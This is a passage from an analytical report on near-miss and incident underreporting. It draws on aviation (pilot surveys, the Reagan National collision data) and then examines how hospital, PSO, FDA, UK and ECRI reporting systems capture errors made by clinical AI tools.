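| Event | Unreported, without events the crew fully solved | Unreported, all events |
|---|---|---|
| Near miss with something on the ground | 33% of 9 | 67% of 18 |
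| Loss of separation from another aircraft | 25% of 12 | 74% of 34 |
| Wrong route or flight plan entered in the flight computer | 80% of 25 | 97% of 184 |
| Unstable approach continued to landing | 97% of 32 | 99% of 103 |
| Departure from standard procedures | 97% of 140 | 99.9% of 2,707 |
| Wrong take-off data or performance calculation | 100% of 25 | 100% of 156 |

Both columns use the same reports. Pilots filed 9 reports about loss of separation, a reporting rate of 75% if all of them concerned the 12 more serious events and 26% if they were spread over all 34. The share of serious events that went unreported is therefore at least as high as the first column's estimate.

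The last row matters most for AI-assisted work. A pilot who catches a wrong take-off figure is doing much the same thing as a doctor who catches a wrong dose in an AI draft, and these pilots reported none of the 156 cases they remembered. They were much more likely to report a near miss with another aircraft, which is dramatic and involves someone else who might report it first.

These are small numbers, recalled from memory. Some pilots counted up to 1,000 departures from procedure in a year and others counted none, probably because they disagreed about what to count. Still, the contrast between conspicuous and less noticeable events appears elsewhere. Bird strikes usually leave a mark on the aircraft, and Haslbeck and colleagues cite an estimate that pilots leave 20% of those in the US unreported, compared with 70% of incidents in one anesthesia study.

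Haslbeck and colleagues conclude that when airlines rank risks by counting reports, fatigue and departures from procedure will look rarer than they are, and technical problems will look relatively common. A hospital that ranked AI errors by the number of reports would make the same mistake.

### Reports and radar at Reagan National Airport

Radar can supply the number of events without relying on anybody's memory. An accident in Washington gave investigators a reason to make the comparison.

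On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026), testimony by the chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, describes the last minutes. The helicopter's instructor pilot reported seeing the jet, and the controller approved a request to stay clear of it by eye. About 20 seconds before the collision, the controller told the crew to pass behind the jet, but someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone key for 0.8 seconds and blocked the words "pass behind that". A blocked radio call had also caused the airspace mistake that Accascina reported to NASA.

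Six weeks after the crash, Homendy announced that investigators had found 15,214 "close-proximity events" between commercial aircraft and helicopters near the airport from October 2021 to December 2024, FlightGlobal reported. In 85 of them, the aircraft came extremely close, according to Flying. The total averages 390 events a month, the same rate that Price (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, gives for encounters within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. Many such encounters could have been routine at a busy airport where pilots keep their distance by eye.

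Price, who led the board's safety-data group, says that the initial and later estimates of close encounters conflicted and that there was no standard definition of a close encounter. Her presentation compares several counts with the reports people had filed. The reporting systems received an average of just over 18 reports a year of close calls between airplanes and helicopters near the airport.

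| Airplane and helicopter encounters | Per month | Per year | 18 reports as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 1 nautical mile and 400 feet vertically | 390 | 4,680 | 0.4% |
| Within 1,000 feet | 65.6 | 787 | 2.3% |
| Within 500 feet | 5.6 | 67 | 27% |

People reported about one in four near misses or about one in 250, depending on the distance at which an encounter counts as a near miss. The shares and yearly totals are calculated from Price's figures. The shares are rough, and the reports may not all concern the closest encounters.

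AviatorDB's press release says a 2024 academic study estimated that 97% to 99% of near misses go unreported. AviatorDB does not name the study or its authors, and no published 2024 study that fits the description is easy to find. The figures for Reagan National give a similar unreported share, 97.7%, if every encounter within 1,000 feet counts as a near miss, but the share falls to 73% for encounters within 500 feet. The survey of airline pilots also has figures of 97% and 99.9%, but these are from 2015 and concern departures from procedure. Its figures for near misses between aircraft are far lower. The claim may be a garbled version of a sound finding, but until someone produces the study, it should not serve as the reporting rate for aviation, let alone for AI.

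### What makes people report more

Reporting rose sharply in Denmark after the law began protecting aviation staff who reported mistakes. Until 2001, Danish air traffic controllers who reported a mistake risked punishment and exposure in the press. That year parliament passed a law that required aviation staff to report, kept the reports confidential and barred penalties based on them, with exceptions such as gross negligence. Naviair, which runs Danish air traffic control, had been receiving about 15 reports a year and says it received more than 900 in the first year under the new law.

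Danish airspace cannot have become 60 times more dangerous in a year, so nearly all of the increase must have come from controllers' greater willingness to file reports. It is less clear how much of this was due to the protection, because the law also made reporting compulsory and a public debate had drawn attention to the subject. Naviair's experience is strong evidence that controllers had been silent about hundreds of events, but it does not show whether accidents became less likely.

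The evidence for shorter forms and feedback is less dramatic, and their effects are harder to separate. Evans and colleagues (2007) tested a package of staff education, easier ways to file reports, changes in how managers handled them, and better feedback in South Australian hospitals. They compared ten units that received the package with ten that did not. On inpatient wards, the package added about 60 reports per 10,000 occupied bed days. The trial did not measure injuries, and because the units received everything together, it cannot show whether a shorter form alone would have worked.

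Haslbeck and colleagues asked pilots why they did not write reports. Short-haul pilots put the complicated, slow software first, while long-haul pilots put their superiors' negative reactions first, followed by the sense that reporting changed nothing. When asked about the past ten years, 47% of the pilots said they now wrote fewer reports and only 3% said they wrote more. An easier form would have helped the short-haul pilots, but it would not have changed the reactions that long-haul pilots expected from their superiors.

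The International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations told Barrington that many aviation incidents still go unreported because people are afraid of management. Kolomiiets cites interviews in which pilots operating in Greece mentioned fears about blame, stigma and their careers.

*The 'Reporting Vicious Circle'*, by the British pilots' union BALPA, explains how low reporting leads to even less reporting. When few reports arrive, an airline concludes that it has the risk under control and does nothing, and the regulator has no evidence to the contrary. Pilots see that nothing happens and report even less. BALPA gives no numbers for this, but the long-haul pilots' answers fit it. If BALPA is right, feedback encourages reporting only when the organization has acted on earlier reports.

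### Whether reports prevent harm

A reporting system prevents harm only if someone with authority reads a report and makes a change that works. Studies of reporting usually count only the reports, because accidents at a single airline or hospital are too rare to measure a change, and because a country that introduces a reporting system changes many other things at the same time. The US aviation scheme has covered the whole country since it opened, so it has no comparison group.

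*How Effective Are Incident-Reporting Systems for Improving Patient Safety?* (Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey, 2015) reviewed 43 studies of hospital incident reporting. It found some evidence that reports led to changes in particular settings and processes, but little evidence that they improved outcomes. This is weak support for reporting, but few of the studies could have detected a benefit, so some lack of evidence is to be expected.

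The inspector general's findings suggest why any benefit from reporting might be small. Hospitals investigated few of the harm events they had captured, and even fewer led to improvements. These included training staff and watching more closely for similar events, which leave the cause of an error in place. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events* reports that the inspector general found much the same more than a decade ago. The inspector general now recommends that federal agencies agree on a common definition of harm, and still lists that recommendation as unimplemented.

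Carl Macrae, a British safety researcher, made the best-known version of this criticism in *The problem with incident reporting* (2016). He argues that healthcare copied aviation's collection of reports but not enough of the follow-up work. Hospitals encourage staff to report everything, treat a growing count as a sign of success, and end up with more reports than anybody can investigate. He would prefer fewer, more significant reports and people with the time and independence to look into them. The nurse who said her colleagues would "drown in paperwork" had a similar worry about the staff who file the reports.

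Pham, Girard and Pronovost (2013) defend reporting in *What to do with healthcare incident reporting systems*, but they accept that reports cannot measure error rates, compare hospitals or track changes over time, and that they often fail to produce strong remedies. They think reports are valuable because they reveal local hazards and let hospitals pool experience of events too uncommon for one hospital to understand. On this view, a low reporting rate is tolerable, because one good report of a confusing drug label can be enough to get the label changed, even if 50 other nurses who misread it never reported it.

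Both sides want someone to act on the reports, and neither puts much value on how many there are. They disagree mainly about whether to keep inviting every report. An AI tool can repeat the same fault for many doctors, which is a reason to keep doing so, but a hospital that invites every report needs someone whose job is to compare them.

The collision in Washington provides evidence for both sides. The few reports filed described complex airspace, radio problems, controllers working combined positions and helicopters flying above recommended altitudes, all consistent with the circumstances of the crash. Radar could show that aircraft had come close, but people had to explain what it was like to work there. Eighteen reports a year were enough to explain this, and a higher reporting rate would probably have added little.

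Nobody with the power to move the route used this information in time. NTSB investigators found that the probable cause was the Federal Aviation Administration's placement of a helicopter route close to a runway approach path, together with its failure to regularly review routes and available data and to act on recommendations. According to Price, the people who could have used the data had limited awareness of it, and some systems had not been used to track close encounters before the accident. Helicopter operators did not know when their aircraft had set off an airliner's collision-avoidance system. A working group had proposed ways to make the helicopter route safer, but its efforts were largely informal and the proposals led to no changes.

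The Army's safety system, by contrast, had no reports of mishaps, near misses or hazards involving helicopters near the airport. Its helicopter crews took little part in voluntary reporting, and it had no program for monitoring helicopters' flight data. Yet radar records showed that 49% of helicopters on the route had exceeded its altitude limits at least once. An Army officer looking only at the safety system would have seen no sign of a problem, much as BALPA describes.

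The safety board approved 74 findings and 50 recommendations in its accident investigation, according to NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*. Price's group proposed some of them, including two recommendations to the aviation agency on safety data. The findings do not prove that acting on the reports would have prevented the crash, which could still have happened in another way with a different route or a separate helicopter controller. But given the findings, a failure to act explains the crash better than a lack of information does.

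A hospital can avoid part of this problem by deciding beforehand who must answer a report about its AI tool, and by when. If an AI scribe leaves out a diagnosis, that person would need the authority to switch off a note template or demand a correction from the vendor. A safety office that can only forward the complaint is in roughly the same position as the helicopter working group.

### Public-records laws and the airports

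Information can also fail to reach the people who could act on it because they would be legally required to publish it. In 2026, a US Senate aviation subcommittee held a hearing on close calls, days after a Delta flight at Boston had to abandon a landing as another airliner took off from an intersecting runway. Senator Shelley Moore Capito asked whether the official data gave the full picture. Chris Sununu, head of the airlines' trade association, said the data exist but the public sees only a fraction of the near misses. There are "hundreds of them every single day", he said, according to AVweb.

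Todd Hauptli, president of the American Association of Airport Executives, said that other parties are sometimes reluctant to give airports safety information for fear that it will become public. Many airports are public bodies, and public-records laws can oblige them to release what they hold. This gap matters more for prevention because airports are responsible for much of what causes trouble on the ground, such as signs, markings, vehicle roads and driver training. An airport that could repaint a confusing marking may therefore never learn that pilots keep misreading it.

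His association wants Congress to bar airports from disclosing data from their safety programs to anyone except certain operators certified by the aviation agency. That would encourage candor, but airports use public money, and a resident who suspects that an airport has ignored a hazard for years would lose one way of finding out. AVweb describes the problem as how to protect raw hazard reports while leaving room for accountability.

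Denmark resolved the same conflict by keeping the reports secret, and NASA's system avoids some of it by destroying the names and publishing a de-identified account. Either approach would be narrower than withholding everything an airport's safety program produces. Congress could protect the raw reports and the identities of the people who filed them, and still require airports to publish which hazards they confirmed and what they did about them. A public hospital that collects reports of AI errors may face a similar choice, but its reports also contain patients' information.

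### A framework for telling risk from willingness to report

As'ad, a quality specialist at a Saudi hospital group, designed a three-level framework to address whether a rise in reported near misses means more danger or more candid reporting. He based it on existing literature and has not tested it in a hospital.

At the first level, a hospital adopts common definitions and divides its near misses by patient-days, so that a busy month doesn't appear more dangerous than it was. It also divides reported near misses by reported harmful events. It plots the rate on a control chart, a graph with limits that show how much variation to expect by chance. Only a point outside the limits or another recognized pattern counts as a signal.

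The second level uses a denominator suited to each kind of work, such as 10,000 doses in the pharmacy or 1,000 specimens in the laboratory. Each unit compares itself only with its own past, because staff in other units may simply report more. For an AI tool, the natural denominator would be the number of recommendations or drafted notes.

At the third level, the hospital scores each near miss by the worst reasonable outcome if nobody had caught it, and adds up the scores. It also tracks the "learning yield", which is the share of near misses that led to a corrective action within 90 days, and the share of those actions still in place at 180 days. Managers compare the near misses with harm rates, the total number of reports and staff surveys on safety culture.

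In an invented example from As'ad, a hospital with 50,000 patient-days in one quarter records 50 harmful incidents and 10 near misses, or 0.2 near misses per 1,000 patient-days. Five of the near misses are minor, three moderate, one major and one potentially catastrophic. Weighting these categories 1, 2, 3 and 5 gives a severity index of 19. Three corrective actions within 90 days give a learning yield of 30%, and two of the three are still in place at 180 days.

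The learning yield may be the most useful part of the framework, because it measures the step at which the inspector general found hospitals failing. As'ad cautions that it shows how an organization responds, not whether the response reduced harm. The severity index is less useful for distinguishing greater risk from greater willingness to report. If staff become twice as willing to report and the mix of events stays the same, the index doubles along with the number of reports.

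Control charts also need more reports than many hospitals will receive about one tool. On a standard chart for counts, the limits lie three standard deviations from the average, and the standard deviation is about the square root of the average. With an average of 10 near misses a quarter, the limits are 10 ± 3√10, or roughly 0.5 to 19.5, so the count could nearly double without crossing the upper limit. With an average of 5, as in the illustration at the start of this section, the upper limit would be about 11.7, so a rise to 10 would not cross it either. As'ad recommends combining periods when numbers are small, and says the third level works best with at least several dozen near misses a quarter.

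His guide to interpretation gives likely explanations for common trends. If near misses rise while harm falls or stays flat, he suggests staff are catching more and reporting more openly. If both near misses and total reports rise, the culture may be improving while the system is under strain. If near misses and harm both fall, he warns managers to suspect a drop in reporting before celebrating.

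The guide has no entry for near misses falling while harm rises. One would expect this pattern if staff stopped checking an AI tool, because they would catch fewer errors and more would reach patients. A hospital using the framework for AI should add this combination and treat it as the most urgent. The warning may also come late, because the harm figures in As'ad's example are reported incidents. When hospitals miss around half of the harm that a records review finds, reported harm can fall for the same reason as reported near misses.

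An independent count of errors would avoid this problem. As'ad mentions audits as a way to test what share of errors gets reported. In the opening example, if the hospital checks 500 of the 10,000 recommendations at random and finds 10 errors, its best estimate is 200 errors in all, though the true total could plausibly be anywhere from about 100 to 370. Five reports would then imply a reporting rate of between 1% and 5%, which is imprecise but far more informative than the report count alone.

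The audit can also show why errors go unreported. For each error in an AI scribe's drafts, the hospital can look at the note the doctor signed. If the error is still there, the doctor probably never noticed it, and the remedy is better checking or a better tool. If the doctor corrected it but filed no report, the hospital can ask why, and a shorter form or a firmer promise of protection might help.

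## Whether healthcare incident systems capture AI errors

A doctor or nurse in an American hospital can report an AI error through three established channels: the hospital's own event-reporting system, a federally certified Patient Safety Organization, or the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. These channels offer different protections and fail to capture AI errors at different points.

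In the nifedipine example, suppose the doctor works at a hospital's clinic and signs the scribe's draft without noticing the wrong drug. Months later, the hospital admits her patient for surgery. A pharmacist reviewing the medication list asks about the nifedipine, learns that the patient has never taken it, and removes it before anyone gives her a dose.

### The hospital's own reporting system

The pharmacist would probably start with the hospital's own system, usually an online form with menus for event type and severity and a box for a description. A safety office reads the reports and involves the managers concerned. Unless the hospital accepts anonymous reports, the employer knows who wrote each one, so the writer's main protection is whatever just-culture promise the hospital has made. Depending on the state, peer-review laws may keep the hospital's analysis out of court.

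The pharmacist sees a signed note with a doctor's name on it. She would choose "medication error" from the menu and write that the doctor had listed the wrong drug, and the safety office would remind the doctor to read her own notes. The hospital would have a record of the near miss, but a later search for AI errors would not find it.

At an event covered by Healthcare Innovation, Economou said that health systems still have no standard way to detect when AI contributed to a safety event or near miss. Many also can't consistently link an event to a particular AI system. She listed problems that often fall outside traditional reporting, such as hallucinations, over-reliance and disruption to how people work. Staff may not think of these as safety events.

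One report can still reveal a fault that affects a whole hospital. The Patient Safety Authority (2025), a Pennsylvania state agency, describes a nurse who noticed one Sunday night that her pager was not receiving heart-monitor alarms. She sent test pages to her colleagues, found that none of their pagers worked either, and told the nursing supervisor. The whole hospital had lost its alarms, and no other unit had noticed. The nurse could confirm the fault in minutes because a pager either receives a test message or doesn't, whereas the pharmacist has no such test for a scribe.

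### Patient Safety Organizations and their legal privilege

The hospital can pass the pharmacist's report to a Patient Safety Organization (PSO), a type of body Congress created in 2005. The hospital gathers reports and its own analysis in a protected file and sends them to the PSO, which looks for patterns across its members. Federal law makes this material privileged, so courts cannot order its release and a patient's lawyer cannot use it as evidence, with narrow exceptions such as some criminal cases. The law also forbids employers to punish someone for reporting to a PSO in good faith.

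The privilege doesn't cover the patient's chart or reports that the hospital must make under other laws. But it gives hospitals a reason to be candid about AI, because vendors' contracts tend to leave hospitals with the liability. A hospital might hesitate to record that its doctors sign AI drafts without reading them if a lawyer could later obtain the document.

Like NASA in aviation, a patient safety organization (PSO) cannot fine or discipline anyone. But it normally receives reports through the hospital, so the employer has already read what the pharmacist wrote. The same happens when an airline forwards a pilot's report to NASA.

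A patient safety organization (PSO) can miss an AI error when the report it receives labels the error as something else. The PSO that ECRI runs with the Institute for Safe Medication Practices has gathered more than 8 million reports, according to ECRI. If 40 hospitals using the same AI scribe each reported one wrong-drug error, the PSO would have 40 medication errors and no sign of a connection unless the reports named the software. The privilege that protects these reports also limits who can learn from them. Other hospitals and the vendor see only what the PSO can publish without identifying anyone, although the reporting hospital can still complain to the vendor using its ordinary records.

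### Device reports to the FDA

The FDA's rules put the heaviest duty on manufacturers, who must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if they happened again. Most reports are due within 30 days, or within five if the danger requires immediate action (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025, *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*). Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries but not malfunctions. Doctors' offices don't have to report, and individual clinicians and patients may report voluntarily.

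The FDA publishes the reports without the names of patients or reporters, and federal law generally keeps hospitals' reports out of evidence in private lawsuits. For decades the public has searched the reports in a database called MAUDE. In March 2026 the FDA announced that a new system covering all its products would replace MAUDE that May. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) notes that the launch does not change what companies must submit.

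The malfunction rule is the only part of the scheme that requires anyone to report a near miss. It applies to the manufacturer, which often learns of a near miss only when a user complains.

No FDA rule requires the vendor to report or investigate the nifedipine error, because AI scribes are generally outside the agency's remit. In 2016 Congress removed several kinds of software from the legal definition of a device, including administrative software and some tools that advise clinicians and let them review the basis of the advice. Scribe makers generally treat their products as documentation software. The pharmacist could still report the error to the FDA.

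Software that looks for bleeding on brain scans is a medical device, yet a missed bleed may not count as a malfunction. If the maker told the FDA that its software finds 90% of bleeds, missing one in ten is normal performance. Babic and colleagues give the example of a tool that puts a patient's chance of having a disease at 80%. If the patient turns out to be healthy, nobody can tell from that one case whether the tool failed. But if the tool gives the same estimate for 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is miscalibrated. A system that collects reports one patient at a time will not reveal this pattern.

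Others read the duty more broadly. *Is post-market surveillance of AI devices working?*, from the British regulatory consultancy Hardian Health, argues that a cancer missed by a detection tool should surely trigger a mandatory report, since the patient could die. Some manufacturers seem to agree. HeartFlow, whose software estimates blood flow in the arteries of the heart, reports possible false negatives to the FDA after reviewing its own results. As long as companies interpret the rule differently, the number of reports about a device depends partly on how conscientious its maker is.

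### What researchers found in the FDA's database

Macquarie University's *AI enabled medical devices raise safety concerns* describes a 2023 analysis of 266 safety events reported to the FDA over six years. In 82% of them, the problem was in acquiring the data that the AI needed, and in 11% it was in the device, including its algorithm. Patients were harmed in 16%. Only 4%, or about 11 events, were near misses in which a user recognized the danger and intervened, although this is the kind of near miss that people are best placed to report.

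A year later, Ratwani and his colleagues asked whether such reports could support a national AI safety program. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) reviewed 429 reports about AI-enabled devices. AI may have contributed to the reported event in 108 of them (25.2%), and another 148 (34.5%) contained too little information to tell.

Newer analyses cover many more devices. Babic and colleagues linked FDA-cleared devices to later reports about them. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined what manufacturers disclose and how many adverse event reports the FDA had received. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) searched MAUDE and manufacturers' safety notices from 18 European countries by product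 and manufacturer name. Reuters journalists did their own count for *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*.

| Analysis | AI devices covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Babic and colleagues | 823 | 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 |
| *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* | 691 | 489 reports, all about 36 devices (5.2%) |
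| Ren and colleagues | 903 | 52 devices (5.8%) with any report in MAUDE by August 2024 |
| Reuters | 1,357 | At least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 |

The totals differ because each analysis used a different device list, time period and method of matching reports to products. But the two that counted devices both found that about 19 in 20 AI devices have no reports.

Hardian Health found the same lack of reports for stand-alone AI software. It lists ten product categories, with 244 authorized devices, in which it found no adverse events or recalls. One category includes 83 tools that alert radiologists to urgent scans, much like the brain-bleed software. Babic and colleagues list two reports in that category, so the count of zero is slightly off, but two is still very few for dozens of products.

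Hardian Health considers three explanations: nobody uses the devices, they never go wrong, or nobody reports when they do. It favors the last, because radiologists readily describe AI mistakes but, it bets, have never reported one to the FDA. The company, which advises device makers on regulation, is guessing about what radiologists do. The guess is reasonable, though some of the missing reports may concern errors that manufacturers honestly regard as normal performance.

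Most of the existing reports have little to do with advice that a clinician accepts or rejects. Of the 943 that Babic and colleagues found, 319 concerned a machine that identifies microbes and 275 concerned a home glucose meter that works with a phone app. In their breakdown, the four largest product categories account for 776 reports, or 82%, which contradicts their statement that fewer than five devices account for more than 98%. They caution that a company with many reports may simply be the most diligent at filing them.

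A device's presence in the database doesn't mean its AI failed, either. Several of the glucose-meter reports described user mistakes, such as using an expired cartridge of test strips. Both deaths in the dataset involved people who used the meter, and neither report connected the device with the death. Another report described a HeartFlow analysis that wrongly reassured a patient who later needed urgent treatment. The company traced the mistake to one of its human analysts, but the event stayed in the database as an injury involving an AI device.

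Many reports also lack the details needed to resolve this. Babic and colleagues found that none of the 943 reports gave the event's location. In 73%, they could not tell whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43% for medical devices in general. Another 32% lacked the event date, without which nobody can work out which version of the software was running.

Of the 1,401 reports that Reuters counted, at least 115 (8%) mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. One alleged that Sonio Detect, a prenatal ultrasound tool, was mislabeling fetal body parts, but did not say that anyone had been harmed. At least 16 said that AI-assisted heart monitors from Medtronic had failed to recognize abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that its device had missed only one. It blamed some of the others on how the data appeared on screen and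 some on "user confusion". Outsiders cannot check this from the reports. A hospital has as much reason to want a report when a confusing display leads a doctor to overlook an alert as when the algorithm misses an abnormal rhythm.

The TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations, is the most serious case. The FDA received eight reports about it in the roughly three years before its maker added AI in 2021, and has received at least 100 since. By November 2025, the reports described at least ten injuries, including two strokes. Both stroke patients are suing. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns the product, told Reuters that the reports show only that the system was in use when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence links the AI to the injuries.

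A twelvefold increase is a good reason to investigate, but it can't settle the dispute. The reports don't show how many operations were performed, and surgeons and lawyers may report more readily once they have heard of other cases.

Ren and colleagues found that companies had recalled 43 of the 903 devices by August 2024, and that 22 of those had no report in MAUDE and no safety notice in Europe. Some manufacturers will have found the fault through their own testing, and searching by name may have missed some reports. Still, a hospital watching both sources would have had no early warning for about half of the recalled devices. Among the recalled devices that did have reports, the most common problem was how people had used the device, or their failure to use it as the manufacturer expected.

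### What Pennsylvania found in its hospital reports

Device databases leave out scribes, chatbots and many other tools that hospitals use, so hospital reports should give a broader picture. Pennsylvania is a useful example because it requires hospitals to report events that could have injured a patient as well as those that did. In 2025 its hospitals filed 32 reports per 1,000 days of patient care.

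In October 2025, the Patient Safety Authority, which runs the system, published Taylor's *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Patient Safety Events*, a preliminary search of these reports for AI. Very few of the reports described AI as a cause or contributing factor. In most of the limited sample, AI had helped to detect a problem, such as by finding something on a scan that a person had missed. In other reports, software predicted that a patient was about to get out of bed, but staff could not get there before the patient fell. Where AI had contributed to the event, it had misread an image, or a newly installed program had produced so many notifications that staff were slow to find an urgent one.

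The search did not include a count, so it cannot be used to calculate a rate. Its results are also skewed by how people write reports. Writers naturally mention the AI when it catches a radiologist's mistake, because that is how the mistake was discovered, but when a radiologist goes along with the AI's mistake, they describe a misread scan without mentioning the AI. The database could therefore make AI look more helpful and less harmful than it is.

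The Patient Safety Authority adds that its analysts may overlook an event if the report doesn't include "artificial intelligence," "AI," or the product's name. The agency now asks hospitals to put "AI" and the software's name in the description. This takes almost no effort and would make future searches far more reliable, but it works only when the person writing the report already suspects the AI played a part.

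The Pennsylvania study appears to be the only recent search for AI in a large collection of hospital event reports, and it is preliminary. The evidence on hospitals' own reporting systems is therefore much more limited than the evidence on devices, although hospitals' systems cover far more of the AI that clinicians use.

### England's reporting service and the Yellow Card scheme

England has a single national service for hospital event reports, Learn from Patient Safety Events. Staff mostly record events in their own organization's system, which passes them on. NHS England's *NRLS to LFPSE Transition Report* states that most records come from acute hospitals and that the service cannot show how many safety events occur. NHS England intends to revise the service's questions to capture more detail about how things go wrong.

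A national service could in principle notice that 40 hospitals had reported problems with the same AI scribe. But it relies on what local staff write, so the false diabetes diagnosis in London would probably have been reported to it as an employee's mistake. If most records come from acute hospitals, the service will also receive relatively few reports from family doctors, who rely on AI scribes and summaries too.

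The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency runs the Yellow Card scheme, through which clinicians and patients can voluntarily report problems with medicines and medical devices. The scheme accepts reports about software and AI that count as devices, and manufacturers have a separate legal duty to report serious incidents. England may also define medical devices more broadly than the United States does. NHS England's 2025 guidance on AI scribes says that tools which use generative AI to summarize a consultation are likely to be medical devices. If so, an English doctor could report the nifedipine error to the regulator as a device problem, while an American doctor could not.

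Staff may not use a reporting channel even when one exists. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases*, a plan for a systematic review, attributes poor reporting of device problems to staff who don't connect the event with the device, don't know how to report it, or work where nobody reports. No published count of AI reports in either British scheme is easy to find. Ren and colleagues searched European safety notices, including British ones, and found notices for only about 40 of the 903 devices.

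### ECRI's reporting network and its survey

In August 2026 ECRI announced that it was expanding its Problem Reporting Network to take reports of errors, malfunctions and near misses involving AI. The network has collected reports about medical devices and technology since 1972. It is free and confidential, and ECRI invites reports of errors that someone caught before they reached a patient. The network accepts reports about AI tools whether or not the FDA regulates them, so the pharmacist could report the nifedipine case.

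ECRI does more with a report than NASA does in aviation. Its clinicians and engineers investigate every submission and tell the sender what they found. If they find a hazard, they send manufacturers, hospitals and regulators a notice with recommendations. Senders therefore get the feedback that Reynard thought essential to keep pilots reporting. But an AI scribe's error is harder to investigate than a faulty pump, which a hospital can send to ECRI. The scribe may have changed since the event, and the recording may be gone.

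ECRI describes the network as confidential, but the federal privilege applies to material that hospitals assemble for a PSO. ECRI also runs a PSO and presents the network as a complement to it. A hospital worried about a lawsuit should ask whether the privilege covers a report before sending it to the network.

Along with the expansion, ECRI published a survey of 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. Over the past year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was incorrect or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The AI tools respondents encountered most often were ambient scribes (37%), followed by decision support built into health records and AI chatbots for clinicians (31% each).

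These percentages are not error rates. Nine percent of 124 is about 11 people, and the announcement doesn't say how ECRI found its respondents or how many hospitals they came from. Even with a random sample, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 14%, and people who have seen a problem may be more likely to answer. The 31% reflects what respondents believed, with no check on whether the output was wrong. Respondents also work in offices where they hear about errors from others, so their answers would miss a doctor who deletes a wrong drug every week without telling anyone. ECRI also had a reason to publicize the problem, since it was asking hospitals to send in reports.

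The 35% who were unsure may be the most useful result. Their job is to know what goes wrong in their organizations, yet they could not say whether they had come across a single wrong AI output in a year. If error rates in practice are similar to those researchers have found in scribes' notes, a hospital that uses a scribe widely will have had many errors. *AI use in diagnostic care, rural care access*, ECRI's list of the top patient-safety concerns for 2026, ranks AI in diagnosis first and the failure to recognize and report harm fifth.

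### What hospitals and accreditors are trying

Duke Health manages more than 100 algorithms, including tools for decision support, note summaries and messages to patients. Economou described three changes to how its staff report problems. Duke is adding a flag to its safety-reporting system so that users can mark that an algorithm was involved. An inbox collects problems that are not safety events, such as a tool that slows people down, and sends them to the team that governs AI. Clinicians who understand AI help review some of the reports and look for the root cause with the people responsible for the tool.

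Babic and colleagues describe an imaginary triage tool that emergency doctors find useless and ignore. Nobody reports a malfunction, because being useless doesn't count as one. The inbox would give these doctors somewhere to report that the tool is useless before they dismiss a warning that matters.

The reviewers may be more valuable than the flag. The pharmacist who found the nifedipine would have had no reason to tick a box about AI, but a reviewer who knew that the clinic used an AI scribe might ask whether it had drafted the note. A hospital with a list of its algorithms and where each is used could prompt that question automatically for any event in a department where an AI tool writes notes or reads scans.

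At the same event, Ratwani said that the AI option in MedStar's reporting system, which he called a weak solution, won't "catch a whole lot" but that hospitals need something in place immediately. MedStar is working toward a recurring assessment of its AI tools. Ratwani's template for it is a test from the Leapfrog Group, a nonprofit that rates hospitals. In that test, hospitals enter orders for simulated patients to see whether their prescribing software warns them about dangerous orders.

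Hospitals could test AI scribes similarly by playing the same recorded consultations to the software every month and comparing the notes with a checklist. This would find omissions that no doctor noticed and show whether an update had made the notes worse. It would not find errors that arise only in situations missing from the recordings, such as an unusual accent or two relatives talking at once, so hospitals would still need reports from staff.

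*AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) proposes a review modeled on the conferences at which doctors discuss cases that went badly. It would accept harms and near misses, including those in which AI's contribution is "uncertain but plausible", so nobody would have to establish that AI contributed before a case was examined. It would also cover clinicians' use of consumer AI tools that the hospital hasn't approved, treating this as a governance and workflow event. Staff will bring such cases only if the hospital has promised not to use them to enforce a ban on those tools.

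Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people, now gives clinicians a small incentive to track AI errors. They can earn credit under its quality-payment program by adding a field for "AI-attributable events" to a safety-reporting system and setting up a process for finding causes and preventing repeats. The description reproduced in MDinteractive's *2026 MIPS IA_PSPA_34* explicitly includes near misses, but it also covers events from any electronic tool that supports clinical decisions. A hospital that followed it literally would record a problem with an ordinary drug-interaction alert in the same field as a chatbot's invented diagnosis, and would have to separate the two to learn anything about AI.

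The most influential guidance is *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, from the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group that includes health systems and technology companies. They released it on September 17, 2025, as a first installment (CHAI, 2025). One of its seven elements is "voluntary, blinded reporting" of AI-related safety events, in which reports identify neither the organization nor the patient.

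The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) advise hospitals to treat an AI near miss like any other patient-safety event. Their examples are unsafe recommendations, biased outputs and a tool that gets much worse after an update. Hospitals should record the event internally and, where appropriate, send de-identified details to a patient safety organization (PSO) or another independent body that can share the lessons. They should use the FDA's reporting channel if the tool is a regulated device. The two groups also recommend that hospitals designate someone to focus on AI safety and set up a way to report problems to vendors and hear from them about updates.

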